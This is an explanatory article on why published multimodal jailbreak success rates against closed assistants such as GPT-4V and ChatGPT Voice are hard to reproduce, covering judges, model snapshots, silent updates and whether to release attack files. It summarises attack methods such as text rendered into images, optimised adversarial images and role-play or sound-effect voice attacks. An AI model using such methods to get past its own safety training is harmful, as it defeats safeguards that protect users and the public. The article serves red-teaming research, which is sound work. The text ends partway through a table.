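# Reproducing multimodal jailbreak results on closed models that change without notice

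## What it means to reproduce a jailbreak result on a closed assistant

Commercial AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept images and speech as well as text, and their providers train them to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets an assistant to answer such a request anyway, and a multimodal jailbreak is one that includes an image or audio. Most of these assistants run on closed models, which outsiders can use only through the provider's app or programming interface (API). Outsiders cannot download the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. When researchers try to reproduce another group's published success rate for an attack on such a system, they sometimes get a very different number and cannot explain why.

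In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) tested an attack that moves the forbidden request out of the text and into a picture. It worked for 34% of requests on GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could read images. A few months later, in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried the same attack on a model with the same product name, and it worked for one request out of 1,445 (0.07%). *PolyJailbreak* (2025) described image attacks of this type as ineffective on several closed models and credited better safety training for images.

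The two percentages suggest that OpenAI found and patched a vulnerability, but they cannot establish this because of how such percentages are produced.

### From a picture to a percentage

Gong and colleagues describe a typical vision assistant as having three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connector converts those into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes an answer from the picture and text together. They say the attack worked because developers had trained the language model to refuse harmful text, but that training did not cover input from images.

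Some voice assistants transcribe speech and pass the text to a model, while others feed the audio to the model directly. GPT-Live-1, which went on general release in September 2026 according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, holds the spoken conversation while a separate backend model can do the reasoning, so one spoken request may pass through two models. The attacker has much the same access in each design. *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (2024) assumed an attacker who can talk to the voice mode and hear its replies but cannot see the system's internals.

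The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which the attack obtains a forbidden answer, under a stated rule for counting success. A tester takes n requests that the assistant ought to refuse and turns each into an adversarial input, meaning the exact image, audio file or text that goes to the model. The tester sends each input up to K times and passes the answers to a judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the common formula, which in slightly simplified form is:

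ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ [1 if J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one t ≤ K, otherwise 0]

Here qᵢ is a request, yᵢₜ is the answer on attempt t, and J is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose a tester sends 50 requests five times each, and the judge marks 20 of the 250 answers as successes, spread over 12 requests. The ASR is 12/50, or 24%, although only 8% of the answers were successes. This measure is called any-of-k success, and extra attempts can raise it but never lower it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the term ASR is misleading, because the rate counts the goals an attacker reached, not the attacks that succeeded. Gong and colleagues' 34% is an any-of-ten figure, with human judges.

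The choice of judge can affect the result more than any other factor. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight text attacks on three open models and scored the results in three ways. For attacks that translate the request into a less widely used language, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases gave an ASR of 96.0%, while a language model following a written marking scheme gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor useful to an attacker.

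### Eight links between the file and the result

Each 1 or 0 in a table of jailbreak results comes out of a chain like this one.

| Link | What happens there | What an outsider can see | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input file | The tester sends an image or recording, usually with some text | All of it, if the original study released its files | The tester |
| Preprocessing | The provider resizes the image or transcribes the speech | Documented settings at most | The provider |
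| Input filter | A classifier checks the request and may block it | A refusal or an error, seldom the cause | The provider |
| System prompt | Standing instructions join the user's input | The tester's own instructions, seldom the provider's | Either |
| Model weights | The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one) | The model's name | The provider |
| Random sampling | The system picks each token partly by chance | Settings, where the interface offers them | Either, and the outcome varies from call to call |
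| Output filter | A classifier checks the answer and may stop or alter it | A missing or cut-off answer, seldom the cause | The provider |
| Judge | A person or model marks success or failure | All of it, if the study published its rules | The tester, or a provider if the judge is a closed model |

The two filters are safety layers, components outside the model that can block or alter an exchange. Gong and colleagues' attack succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4V and an average of 82.5% of the time on six open models. They attributed the gap to one of the filters, a tool that reads text inside images, which they knew about because OpenAI had disclosed it.

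Any one of the eight links can change while the others stay the same. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 encoded images and told customers they did not need to do anything. On 25 September, it fixed a more serious one in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after releasing them, and advised anyone using image inputs to rerun their evaluations. Researchers who tested an image attack on GPT-6 Sol before and after that fix would have tested two different systems with the same name. Some changes don't affect the weights. In February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and stated that the model was the same. OpenAI announced all of these changes. A silent update is a change to the model, its filters or its serving system that the provider does not announce and that leaves the visible name the same.

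A judge's errors can also depend on which model it is judging. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which jailbreaks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and a judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's answers. The measured success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge errs towards "success" on one system and towards "failure" on the other. So an update that altered only the style of a model's answers could change its measured ASR, even with the same judge and no change in safety.

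Gong and colleagues describe their attacker as an ordinary user querying a "static remote instance". A closed model may not be static, because its provider can change it without notice. Outsiders can also hold fewer settings fixed than before. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't accept a custom temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are) or return log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token.

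The 34% and 0.07% results on GPT-4V came from different sets of requests, and the later paper used an automatic classifier instead of human judges. Chen and colleagues also appear to have swapped the identifiers of their two GPT-4 models, which leaves some doubt about which one they attacked. Both papers also attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model whose downloaded copies can't be patched remotely. Gong and colleagues got 84.0% on it and Chen and colleagues got 25.9%, a drop that no provider's repair can explain. Even without an attack, plain text requests to GPT-4V succeeded 18% of the time in the earlier paper and 0% in the later one. A good part of the fall on GPT-4V therefore probably comes from the measurement. That fall is far steeper than the one on LLaVA, so it is a fair guess, but only a guess, that something also changed at OpenAI.

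### Apps, aliases and snapshots

When most people say a model has changed, they mean its weights, which outsiders can identify only by the model's name. In an app, even the name is an unreliable guide, because the provider chooses the model, the system prompt and the filters, and may change any of them at any time.

In each API request, the tester names a model by either an alias or a dated snapshot. The provider may point an alias to a different version at any time. A dated snapshot is a version with a fixed identifier, which the provider says will not change. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page lists the alias `gpt-5` and the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07`.

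Snapshots of the same model can differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 text attacks on each of several OpenAI snapshots, trying to extract a secret that the model had been told to keep. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% of the time on a newer one. If a paper named the model only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo", its results could have come from either snapshot. Of 72 security and software engineering papers from 2023 and 2024, 53 gave too little detail to identify the model, and none of them discussed the problem.

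The provider decides when an alias moves to a new snapshot. On 13 January 2026 OpenAI pointed its `gpt-realtime-mini` and `gpt-audio-mini` voice aliases at new snapshots, and it regularly updates `chat-latest`, the alias for the model currently used in ChatGPT. Anthropic told customers in *The next generation of Claude Models* (2025) that aliases usually move within a week of a new snapshot. An alias doesn't always point to the newest version. In a November 2025 forum thread, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a user listed `gpt-4o` as pointing to a snapshot from August 2024, although OpenAI had released another in November 2024. The thread began when someone asked when the alias had started pointing to the August snapshot.

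A missing date no longer distinguishes an alias from a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that its identifiers have had no date since the Claude 4.6 generation, but that each still refers to one constant underlying model. The only snapshot on OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page, `gpt-5.6-sol`, is also undated, while `gpt-5.6` is an alias. Google says only that stable Gemini models "usually don't change", and its "latest" alias switches with every release, after two weeks' notice by email. A promise about the underlying model, such as Anthropic's, does not explicitly cover a filter in front of it.

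According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the benchmark's next version will check whether a system under test also helped write or grade the attacks. It will compare checkpoints (saved sets of weights) rather than the names under which providers serve them. Outsiders testing a closed model can't make this comparison because they don't have its checkpoint.

### Three tasks called reproduction

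Researchers use the one word for three different jobs.

A same-version repeat sends the original inputs to the model version that the original study attacked. This is the only direct check on the published number. It requires the original files and a snapshot that is still in service, so outsiders can't run it once the provider retires the snapshot. A customer's forum post, *Clarification needed*, quotes an OpenAI notice that gives 10 December 2026 as the shutdown date for `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page schedules a group of older voice and audio models for removal on 20 January 2027.

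A same-name repeat sends the original inputs to whatever system is now offered under the same name. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports one for a set of text attacks. After the researchers released the attack files, success on GPT models fell to about 5% by June 2024, "likely due to safety patches". The cause is uncertain because a same-name repeat cannot show whether the model became safer or a filter now recognises the published files.

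A rebuild tests the idea behind an attack by using its method to make and run new inputs, without the original files. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt text attacks from their papers, and in three of the cases it audited, the new rates differed from the published ones by 0.4, 4.9 and 13.5 percentage points. A rebuild can require small substitutions even when the attack's mechanism stays the same. One of those attacks relied on a helper model from a provider that was no longer available, so the rebuild used another.

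An invented example shows how the answers can differ. A study reports that an image attack succeeded on 30 of 100 requests to an assistant called Vela, and publishes its 100 images. A year later, another team sends the same images to Vela and only one succeeds, so the same-name repeat fails. The team then follows the paper's description to make 100 new images for the same requests, keeping the same judge and number of attempts. This time 28 succeed, so the rebuild passes. The results differ because Vela's provider had blocklisted the published images without fixing the weakness. The 28 still does not confirm the original 30, because the provider has retired last year's Vela and the new images were tested on a different model.

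Readers of such papers need to know which of the three jobs a team did, because an effect can vanish for several reasons that call for different responses. The provider may have repaired the weakness, in which case other developers will want to know which defence worked. A filter may be blocking the test files, which leaves the weakness open to anyone who makes new ones, and a company that trusts the zero may release a vulnerable assistant to its customers. The original rate may have been a lucky sample, since answers vary from call to call, and then there was less to repair than the paper suggested. Or the later team may have tested a different target, so its result doesn't bear on the original claim. Repeating the test on an assistant with the same name is the easiest of the three jobs, but a result of zero is compatible with all four explanations.

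## Finding out which system the original study attacked

A team that wants to repeat a published attack should first identify the system the original study attacked. Some reading and a few emails cost far less than a thousand calls to the wrong model. Even so, the team will fairly often be unable to identify the system, because most papers leave out something essential.

The best count of how often papers fail to identify their model precisely comes from a survey of 72 papers by Evertz and colleagues. It covers papers whose methods depended on a language model, drawn from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers read each paper independently, then compared notes and took the cases they couldn't settle to a larger group. They found this fault, which they called "model ambiguity", throughout 53 papers (73.6%) and in part of the work in nine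 more (12.5%). It was the most common of the nine faults the reviewers checked for, and none of the 62 papers discussed it.

The 73.6% covers open models as well as closed ones, because the definition includes papers that leave out an open model's exact file version or compression level. About half of the papers also used language models as tools, for example to find software bugs, rather than studying the models' safety. Still, anyone who picks up a jailbreak paper from those years should expect it to omit some detail needed to identify the model.

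Results can depend on which snapshot of a model a study used. Evertz and colleagues re-implemented a hate speech detector whose developers had said only that they used GPT-4, and ran it on three snapshots from the GPT-4 family. It caught 82% of the hateful tweets with one snapshot, 62% with another and 41% with the third.

### What to look for, and what to do when it is missing

The first step is to find out whether the study used an app or an API, because that determines which other details exist. A paper that reports a temperature or a token limit almost certainly used the API, and one that mentions a phone, a subscription or a chat window used the app. If the paper has no such clue, the released code usually does, because an API study needs a script that calls the provider. A large number of prompts also suggests the API, since few people will enter 50,000 prompts into an app by hand.

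Customers can also get the same model through a second company. Microsoft resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and withdraws them on its own timetable. According to a mirrored copy of Microsoft's list of retired models, it retired the October 2024 snapshot of `gpt-4o-realtime-preview`, a speech model, on 26 March 2025, while OpenAI kept that snapshot in service until 10 October 2025. A reseller may also add its own filters. If the study's code is available, the web address it calls shows which company served the model. Without code, "GPT-4o through the API" most likely means OpenAI's own service, but the new team should label that as a guess.

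The exact identifier may appear in the paper's appendix or in the code's configuration files. Raw API responses are a better source, if the authors kept them, because they often include the name of the version that produced the output, even when the script specified an alias. Authors sometimes update model names in their code after publication, so it is best to check a copy from around the time of the experiments. If only an alias is available, the dates of the runs and the provider's changelog may narrow it down to one or two snapshots. If two are still in service, it makes sense to test both and report both results.

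An error message doesn't prove that the provider has withdrawn a model, because the published name may never have worked. In the forum thread *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist*, a customer asked about an error for a name that OpenAI had listed in its own deprecation notice. Another user replied that the real identifiers all had "preview" in them.

When a paper gives no dates for its runs, they must have taken place between the provider's release of the model and the paper's first appearance. Timestamps in logs and result files narrow the range further.

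Region and account tier matter mostly in apps, where they can determine which model answers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, when GPT-6 reached the ordinary chat tab in October 2026, subscribers on Plus and more expensive plans got GPT-6 Sol, while users on Free and the cheaper Go plan got GPT-6 Luna. The "Pro" reasoning option ran on GPT-6 Astra. If a paper reports sending images to "GPT-6 in ChatGPT", they could have gone to any of the three. Region can matter too. In December 2024, OpenAI began adding live video and screen sharing to voice conversations, but not for users in the European Union and Switzerland. If a paper doesn't mention the country, the authors' university is only a weak hint.

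Heavy use can also change which model responds. When GPT-5.1 was the newest text model in the app, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's voice mode just got a major upgrade* reported that paid voice sessions began on GPT-4o and dropped to the smaller GPT-4o mini once the user's minutes ran out. A researcher who tested all afternoon could have been switched to the smaller model partway through.

In an API study, the code normally contains the settings and the researchers' system prompt. If the code isn't available, the best substitute for the settings is the provider's documented defaults at the time of the runs, and if the paper never mentions a system prompt, the researchers probably didn't use one. Apps are harder because the provider's system prompt is hidden, and the date of the runs is the only clue to which version was in use. ChatGPT's memory feature can also carry material from one test conversation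 into the next. Until September 2026, the app could move Plus and Pro users from a fast model to a slower reasoning model without their asking. OpenAI has retired that feature but says that ChatGPT can still switch models automatically "for safety purposes", and the requests in a jailbreak study might trigger such a switch.

Only the authors can fill most of the gaps that remain. If asked "which GPT-4o did you use?", they will probably repeat the name already in the paper. It is better to ask for items they can look up, namely one raw response from each model, the first and last timestamps, and the configuration file. For an app study, it also helps to ask for the subscription plan, the country, and any screenshot that shows the settings.

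Asking early helps with voice studies. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*, the company keeps audio clips from its two newer voice modes for 30 days and normally deletes audio from the oldest mode as soon as it has transcribed it. The transcripts stay in the chat history but are not verbatim. After a month, the authors' own recordings are probably the only full record of the app's audio input and output.

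If nobody replies, the new team can still go ahead, provided it marks each detail as stated, inferred or unknown. If the model identifier is unknown, the team can't claim to have repeated the test on the same version.

### A voice study and the model it probably didn't test

A paper can describe its set-up carefully and still misidentify the system it attacked. *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (Xinyue Shen and colleagues, May 2024) reported that fictional role-play raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o's voice mode from 0.033 to 0.778.

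The researchers used 30 questions, five from each of six categories that OpenAI forbids. OpenAI's `tts-1` speech generator turned the text into recordings, which a laptop played aloud to a phone about 10 cm away. The phone was running the ChatGPT app on a Plus account. Two of the researchers judged every answer. The team held about 1,000 conversations this way over ten days and published its code and data.

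The 0.778 is an average over three versions of the attack, or 70 successes in 90 conversations. The 0.033 is a poor baseline because it comes from older text jailbreaks read aloud. These took 171 seconds on average to speak, and the app sometimes began to answer during a pause, before the actual question was read. The plain questions, with no attack, succeeded 23.3% of the time. An increase from 23% to 78% is still large, but much smaller than one from 3%.

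The paper treats GPT-4o's voice mode as a single model that takes in sound directly, so it can pick up tone and emotion. OpenAI demonstrated such a system on 13 May 2024, but said the same day that it was releasing only text and image inputs and text outputs, and that the rest would follow over the coming weeks and months.

Two days later the software developer Simon Willison explained the confusion in a blog post, *ChatGPT in "4o" mode is not running the new features yet* (2024). The app's voice mode from the previous year still worked when a user selected GPT-4o, but it ran on three separate models. Whisper transcribed the speech, a language model answered the transcript, and `tts-1` read the answer out. Willison's annotated screenshot has one arrow pointing to the "4o" label at the top of the screen and another pointing to the headphone button, with the words "Not GPT-4o". On 16 May, OpenAI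 added a notice to the iPhone app saying the new voice mode was still to come.

OpenAI released advanced Voice Mode later than planned. On 25 June, it announced that even a limited trial needed another month (Digital Trends, 2024). It first released the feature to a small group of Plus subscribers on 30 July, according to the date on its own post, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode* (2024). Axios (2024) also reported the start of that release.

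Shen and colleagues must have run their ten days of tests between 13 May, when GPT-4o came out, and the end of the month, when their paper was already public. No ordinary subscriber is known to have had the new mode until two months later, so they probably tested the older chain of three models, in which GPT-4o processed a transcript in the middle step.

This is an inference from dates. OpenAI could have switched the new mode on early for a few accounts, but it would have had to include these researchers' test accounts and then announce in June that the trial had yet to begin. One of the paper's results also fits the older chain. The researchers asked the plain questions in three synthetic voices, and the success rate in every category was identical for all three. We would expect this if a transcriber had turned the three recordings of each question into the same text. The evidence is weak,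 since a model that hears sound directly might also have refused the same questions in each voice.

The 0.778 still stands as a measurement of what the ChatGPT app did in late May 2024. It probably can't support a conclusion about how safely GPT-4o handles sound, because on this reading GPT-4o never received any. A team that repeated the test in August 2024, on an account with the new voice mode, would have attacked a different system. The researchers observed no updates to the model during their ten days. That may well be right, but the app gave them no way to see which models it was running.

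### "ChatGPT Voice" since July 2026

OpenAI has since changed the design again. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 8 July 2026) announced a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time. It passes questions that need a web search or longer reasoning to a separate text model. At launch the text model was GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said it would "continuously update" the choice as it released new models.

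The system changed within weeks. On 9 September, OpenAI let voice users choose GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions and set how much reasoning the model should do. On 23 September, voice conversations gained access to plugins. On 15 October, GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller version, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, began to replace the voice model itself. Both the voice model and the model handling harder questions had changed in just over three months, but the button in the app was still labelled Voice.

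Because of the delegation, a recording of a successful jailbreak won't reliably show which model's safety training failed, a problem the older designs didn't have. The voice model may have answered the forbidden request alone, or the text model may have written the answer for the voice model to speak. Two requests in the same session can take different routes. The short phrases GPT-Live says to signal that it is searching are sometimes a clue.

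Users don't all have the same system on the same day either. By November 2026, according to OpenAI, Free and Go accounts got the small voice model and Plus accounts the full one. A setting in the app also offered some users two older modes, "Advanced" and "Standard". Advanced is the single-model design from July 2024, while Standard still transcribes speech before a text model answers. Both retire on 11 December 2026, when the app will move their remaining users to GPT-Live. Of the systems still running, Standard is the closest to the one Shen and colleagues probably attacked, but only the sequence of transcription and text model is the same. In OpenAI's July demonstration of Standard, the text model was GPT-5.5 Instant.

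The name "ChatGPT Voice" covers more than the phone app. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was also using it for a desktop feature that lets people talk to its programming tool, Codex. If a paper reports an attack on ChatGPT Voice in 2026, the target could therefore be any of several models. To identify it, a reader needs the voice mode, the voice model, the text model behind it and its reasoning level, plus the plan, the region, the app version and the date. If the paper gives only the date and the plan, the release notes can reduce the possibilities to a short list, though they record only the changes OpenAI chose to announce.

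A system attacked through the API is easier to identify, but the study has to name two models. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains that the developer picks the text model, which may come from another company, so "We attacked GPT-Live-1" is an incomplete description. OpenAI also sells developers a separate line of speech models, and results on one line are weak evidence about the other. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced one of these speech models, GPT-Realtime-2, two months before GPT-Live appeared in the app.

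### Which snapshots have gone, and what remains testable

Even if a reader finds the model's exact identifier, the model may no longer be available. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates for its API models. The dates below are for the main image and speech models of the GPT-4 period and the first speech models that followed.

| Model identifier | Input | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4-vision-preview`, `gpt-4-1106-vision-preview` | Images | 6 December 2024 |
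| `gpt-4o-realtime-preview-2024-10-01`, `gpt-4o-audio-preview-2024-10-01` | Speech | 10 October 2025 |
| `gpt-4o-realtime-preview-2024-12-17`, `gpt-4o-realtime-preview-2025-06-03` | Speech | 7 May 2026 |
| `gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09`, `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | Images | 23 October 2026 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, `gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18` | Images | 14 January 2027 |
| `gpt-realtime-2025-08-28`, `gpt-audio-2025-08-28` | Speech | 20 January 2027 |

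The first row is the API version of GPT-4V, the target of many of the early image attacks. Outsiders lost API access to it in December 2024. Recent papers are affected too. Of the ten OpenAI snapshots that Evertz and colleagues attacked with text for their 2025 paper, eight had passed their shutdown dates by the end of October 2026. The other two are scheduled to shut down on 14 January 2027.

Published shutdown dates are not always consistent. OpenAI listed `gpt-4-1106-preview` twice on one page, with shutdowns in March and in October 2026. The same page lists 7 May 2026 for `gpt-4o-audio-preview`, but in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, a customer copied an OpenAI email that gives 23 July for the December 2024 snapshot of that model. For a model still in service, the API's list of models is a useful check, because an entry can include a `shutdown_date` field.

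OpenAI may give as little as two weeks' notice before retiring a preview model, and most of the early image and speech models were previews. For generally available models it promises at least six months, barring safety or compliance problems. It announced the end of the last GPT-4o snapshots on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. A team planning to repeat an image attack on one of those snapshots should send the requests now, before writing the paper.

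Once a snapshot is no longer available, outsiders normally can't repeat the study on the same version. But if the authors saved the model's answers, a new judge can still score them without access to the model. This may be the most informative test left, because the choice of judge can change the success rate substantially.

Many papers attack open models as well as closed ones, and saved copies of the open weights remain usable. A team can rerun the released inputs on the same weights and check whether they reproduce the published open-model figure. If they don't, something is probably wrong with the inputs, code, settings or scoring, and the closed-model figure deserves less trust too. A match makes the closed-model figure somewhat more believable, but that figure remains unchecked.

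Researchers can also test a neighbouring snapshot. For example, they can still run an attack published against `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` on the August 2024 version until mid-January. A low success rate there wouldn't refute the original result, because snapshots of one model can differ so much in resistance. A high rate would at least show that the attack works on a closely related snapshot.

For the Shen study, a team could build a stand-in for the old app from models that OpenAI still offers through its API in early December 2026. These include `tts-1`, which made the recordings, the transcription model `whisper-1`, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI will retire `tts-1` first, on 6 January 2027, so anyone who wants recordings in the same synthetic voice has to make them before then. The stand-in would lack the app's hidden instructions and filters, and its text model would be a few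 months too new. It could still test whether the attack works when GPT-4o receives only a transcript, which is probably what happened in May 2024.

Researchers may have one way to use a withdrawn snapshot. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, and refers them to its sales team. This service is for businesses with software to maintain, and a research group would have to negotiate access before it could count on repeating an experiment.

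## Obtaining or rebuilding the attack inputs and the test code

Once a team has identified the target model, it needs the attack inputs. In the best case, the original images or recordings are public. More often, the team finds only a list of requests, some code and a description, and has to rebuild the inputs from these.

### What a paper can release

A jailbreak study leaves behind five kinds of material, and each lets a second team check something different.

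| Released material | What a second team can do with it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, before any attack | Measure how often the model answers them without an attack, and make new inputs for the same questions | Whether the new inputs resemble the old ones |
| Attack code | Make new inputs by the same procedure | Random choices and the versions of any helper models |
| Finished images or recordings | Send exactly what the original team sent | Whether the target is still the same |
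| Model answers | Score them again with a different judge | Whether the model would give them again |
| A score for each request | Recalculate the ASR and see which requests succeeded | Whether the judge was right |

Missing code is often the easiest gap to fill because a second team can rewrite it from the paper, but no one can regenerate a model's answers after the provider has retired the model.

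*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) says that many studies of text jailbreaks were not reproducible because their prompts were withheld, their code was private or they relied on APIs that kept changing. Its public repository stores the prompt, answer and verdict for each request, along with the attack's settings and the number of queries it used. Its leaderboard entries also include the test date.

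A search found no count of how many multimodal jailbreak papers release their adversarial inputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey from September, marks whether each attack's code is available, but not whether its inputs are. The nearest figure comes from *Jailbreak Foundry*, which found usable code for 22 of the 30 text attacks it rebuilt. This figure also covers code rather than inputs, and it is a poor estimate for the field because *Jailbreak Foundry* chose only papers that used one of two popular test sets.

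Releases are also easy to miscount. In the first version of the JailbreakBench paper, Chao and colleagues stated that HarmBench, another test suite, did not include jailbreak prompts. They later corrected this because HarmBench's developers had posted their jailbreak prompts on a public archive in February 2024.

Two papers give different sizes for MM-SafetyBench, a popular set of image tests. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) lists 1,680 queries, while *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) lists 5,040. The second number is three times the first, and the set's creators made three kinds of image, so one paper is probably counting requests and the other pairs of request and image. If a study says only that it used MM-SafetyBench, a team trying to reproduce it can't tell which images were sent to the model.

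### Why images and recordings are hard to remake

Readers can copy a printed text prompt exactly, but they can't recreate an image exactly from a paper's one-sentence description of it.

The problem is worst for optimised images. The attacker's software starts from an ordinary picture or random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a model more likely to comply. This normally requires the model's weights, so to attack a closed model, the attacker optimises the image on an open stand-in and hopes it will transfer, meaning that it also works on the target. The finished file depends on the starting point, the stand-in, how far the pixels may move and when the process stops, so two teams that run the same code from different random starts will get different files.

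*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used one published method to make three images. Two started from a clean picture, with different limits on how much the pixels could change, and the third started from noise. According to a GPT-4 judge, the three succeeded 55.5%, 45.5% and 73.5% of the time against the larger version of MiniGPT-4, an open model. The study normally optimised images on MiniGPT-4 as a stand-in for the target, but used InstructBLIP, another open model, when MiniGPT-4 was itself the target. A paper could describe any of these images as "an adversarial image optimised with this method".

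Other attacks use an image generator to draw a picture related to the request. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) names its generator and the picture size, 1024 by 1024 pixels. That helps, but image generators usually start from random noise, so a second run will produce a different picture unless it uses the same random seed. How the image is saved also matters, because an image that has passed through a messaging app may look unchanged but have different pixel values. This is a particular worry for attacks that rely on small pixel changes.

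Recordings go through even more steps. The attacker picks a speech generator and a voice, and may then play the result aloud, as Shen and colleagues did with a laptop and a phone. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all alter the sound before the app receives it. Shen and colleagues used the generator `tts-1`, which will soon be unavailable. *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) used Kokoro-82M, which anyone can download and keep, so a later team can at least obtain the same voice.

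The sound of a spoken request can alone make a large difference to whether an attack succeeds. Kumar and colleagues at Enkrypt AI sent spoken requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers to the audio version of GPT-4o. Plain synthetic speech succeeded 25.0% of the time, and versions with a simple sound effect 74.0%. The study didn't test ordinary file compression, which presumably changes the sound much less than a deliberate effect does. Still, a team that remakes the recordings from a transcript can't assume that only the words matter.

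### Chen and colleagues' common test set for GPT-4V

In early 2024, every group was testing image attacks on its own questions with its own scoring. To make results reproducible and comparable, Chen and colleagues assembled 1,445 harmful questions from earlier test sets and papers, covering 11 kinds of forbidden content. They ran 29 text attacks and three image attacks across 11 models and released the questions and code.

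Two of the image attacks used images optimised on MiniGPT-4 as a stand-in. The table gives the share of answers that the judge marked as harmful.

| Target | No attack | First optimised attack | Second optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (the stand-in) | 9.68% | 34.08% | 36.74% |
| CogVLM | 6.95% | 9.68% | 8.38% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.39% | 2.45% | 2.86% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.93% | 15.75% | 17.11% |
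| Fuyu | 8.66% | 6.75% | 6.27% |
| GPT-4V | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The images worked well on the model they were made for, but raised the success rate on other models by at most 2.7 percentage points. On two models, the questions succeeded slightly more often without the attack. Chen and colleagues mainly attribute the zero success rates on GPT-4V to the fact that both methods left the harmful question in plain text next to the image, where the model could recognise it and refuse.

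At least one of these methods produces a universal image, a single file that the attacker can attach to any request. The 1,445 tests of that method may therefore have used only one image, and a different random start might have produced one that worked better or worse.

Weng and colleagues later ran the same method on LLaVA-1.5, again with MiniGPT-4 as the stand-in. According to the GPT-4 judge, their three images succeeded between 44.5% and 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.75% for Chen and colleagues. The two studies used different requests and judges, and Weng and colleagues' table of attack results does not include requests sent without an attack, so it is hard to say how much the images contributed. But a model update does not explain the gap, because LLaVA-1.5 is an open model.

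A success rate of zero for a rebuilt optimised image attack on a closed model is close to what the 2024 results would predict, so it is weak evidence that the provider has fixed anything. A zero with the original image file would be far more informative, provided that file had previously worked on the closed model.

### Whether to release the files

The files that matter most for checking a result are also the easiest to misuse. Anyone can upload a finished image, while using a description of an optimisation method takes programming skill. Releasing a universal image releases the attack for every request. Authors may also have promised the provider to withhold their files until it fixes the weakness. Kumar and colleagues notified providers before publishing and say they left out "exploitable details". Their appendix calls one of the test sets publicly available and refers readers to the ethics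 statement for how they released it, but the statement doesn't explain this.

Chao and colleagues took the opposite position in 2024. They sent their prompts and results to leading AI companies, then published everything, and gave three reasons.

They pointed out that the code for most jailbreak attacks was already public, so malicious users could make their own prompts. Many descriptions of attacks are public too, including 6,366 records that *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) compiled from openly available papers. The argument is weaker for a finished image that took skill and computing time to make.

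They also argued that search engines could already find most of the information their 100 test requests asked for. That argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because current models can do much more than repeat what is on the web. It also covers only the test requests, while an attacker can reuse a good attack on other requests.

Their last reason was that developers can use the released prompts to train more resistant models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* repeated this reason in 2025. The benefit is real, but it makes the original results harder to reproduce. A provider that trains on the prompts changes the model, so the next team to send them will get a lower attack success rate.

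Authors who don't want to publish their files have some options in between:

- **Access on request.** The authors, or an institution acting for them, give the files to researchers who can show a good reason. This works for as long as somebody answers the emails, and somebody has to decide who counts as a researcher.
- **Release after a delay.** The provider gets time to fix the weakness before the files become public. On closed models the delay can defeat its own purpose, because the original model may be gone by the time a six-month embargo ends.
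- **Published hashes.** A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file, and changing even one pixel changes it completely. If the authors print the hashes in the paper, anyone who later receives the files can confirm that they are the originals.

Hashes are easy to publish and reveal nothing useful to an attacker, so a team has little excuse for leaving them out. However, a hash doesn't let anyone run the test, and it can't prove that the file produced the reported answer. The team also has to compute the hash from the exact file it sent to the model, since a re-saved copy won't match.

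### What a shared test harness fixes

A test harness is shared software that fixes the requests, attack code, model settings and scoring so that results from different teams can be compared. The published results for a single attack show why one is needed. Gong and colleagues' attack, which moves the request into a picture, appears in several later studies. Four studies, including the original, tested it on LLaVA-1.5.

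| Study | How it decided what counted as success | Success rate on LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
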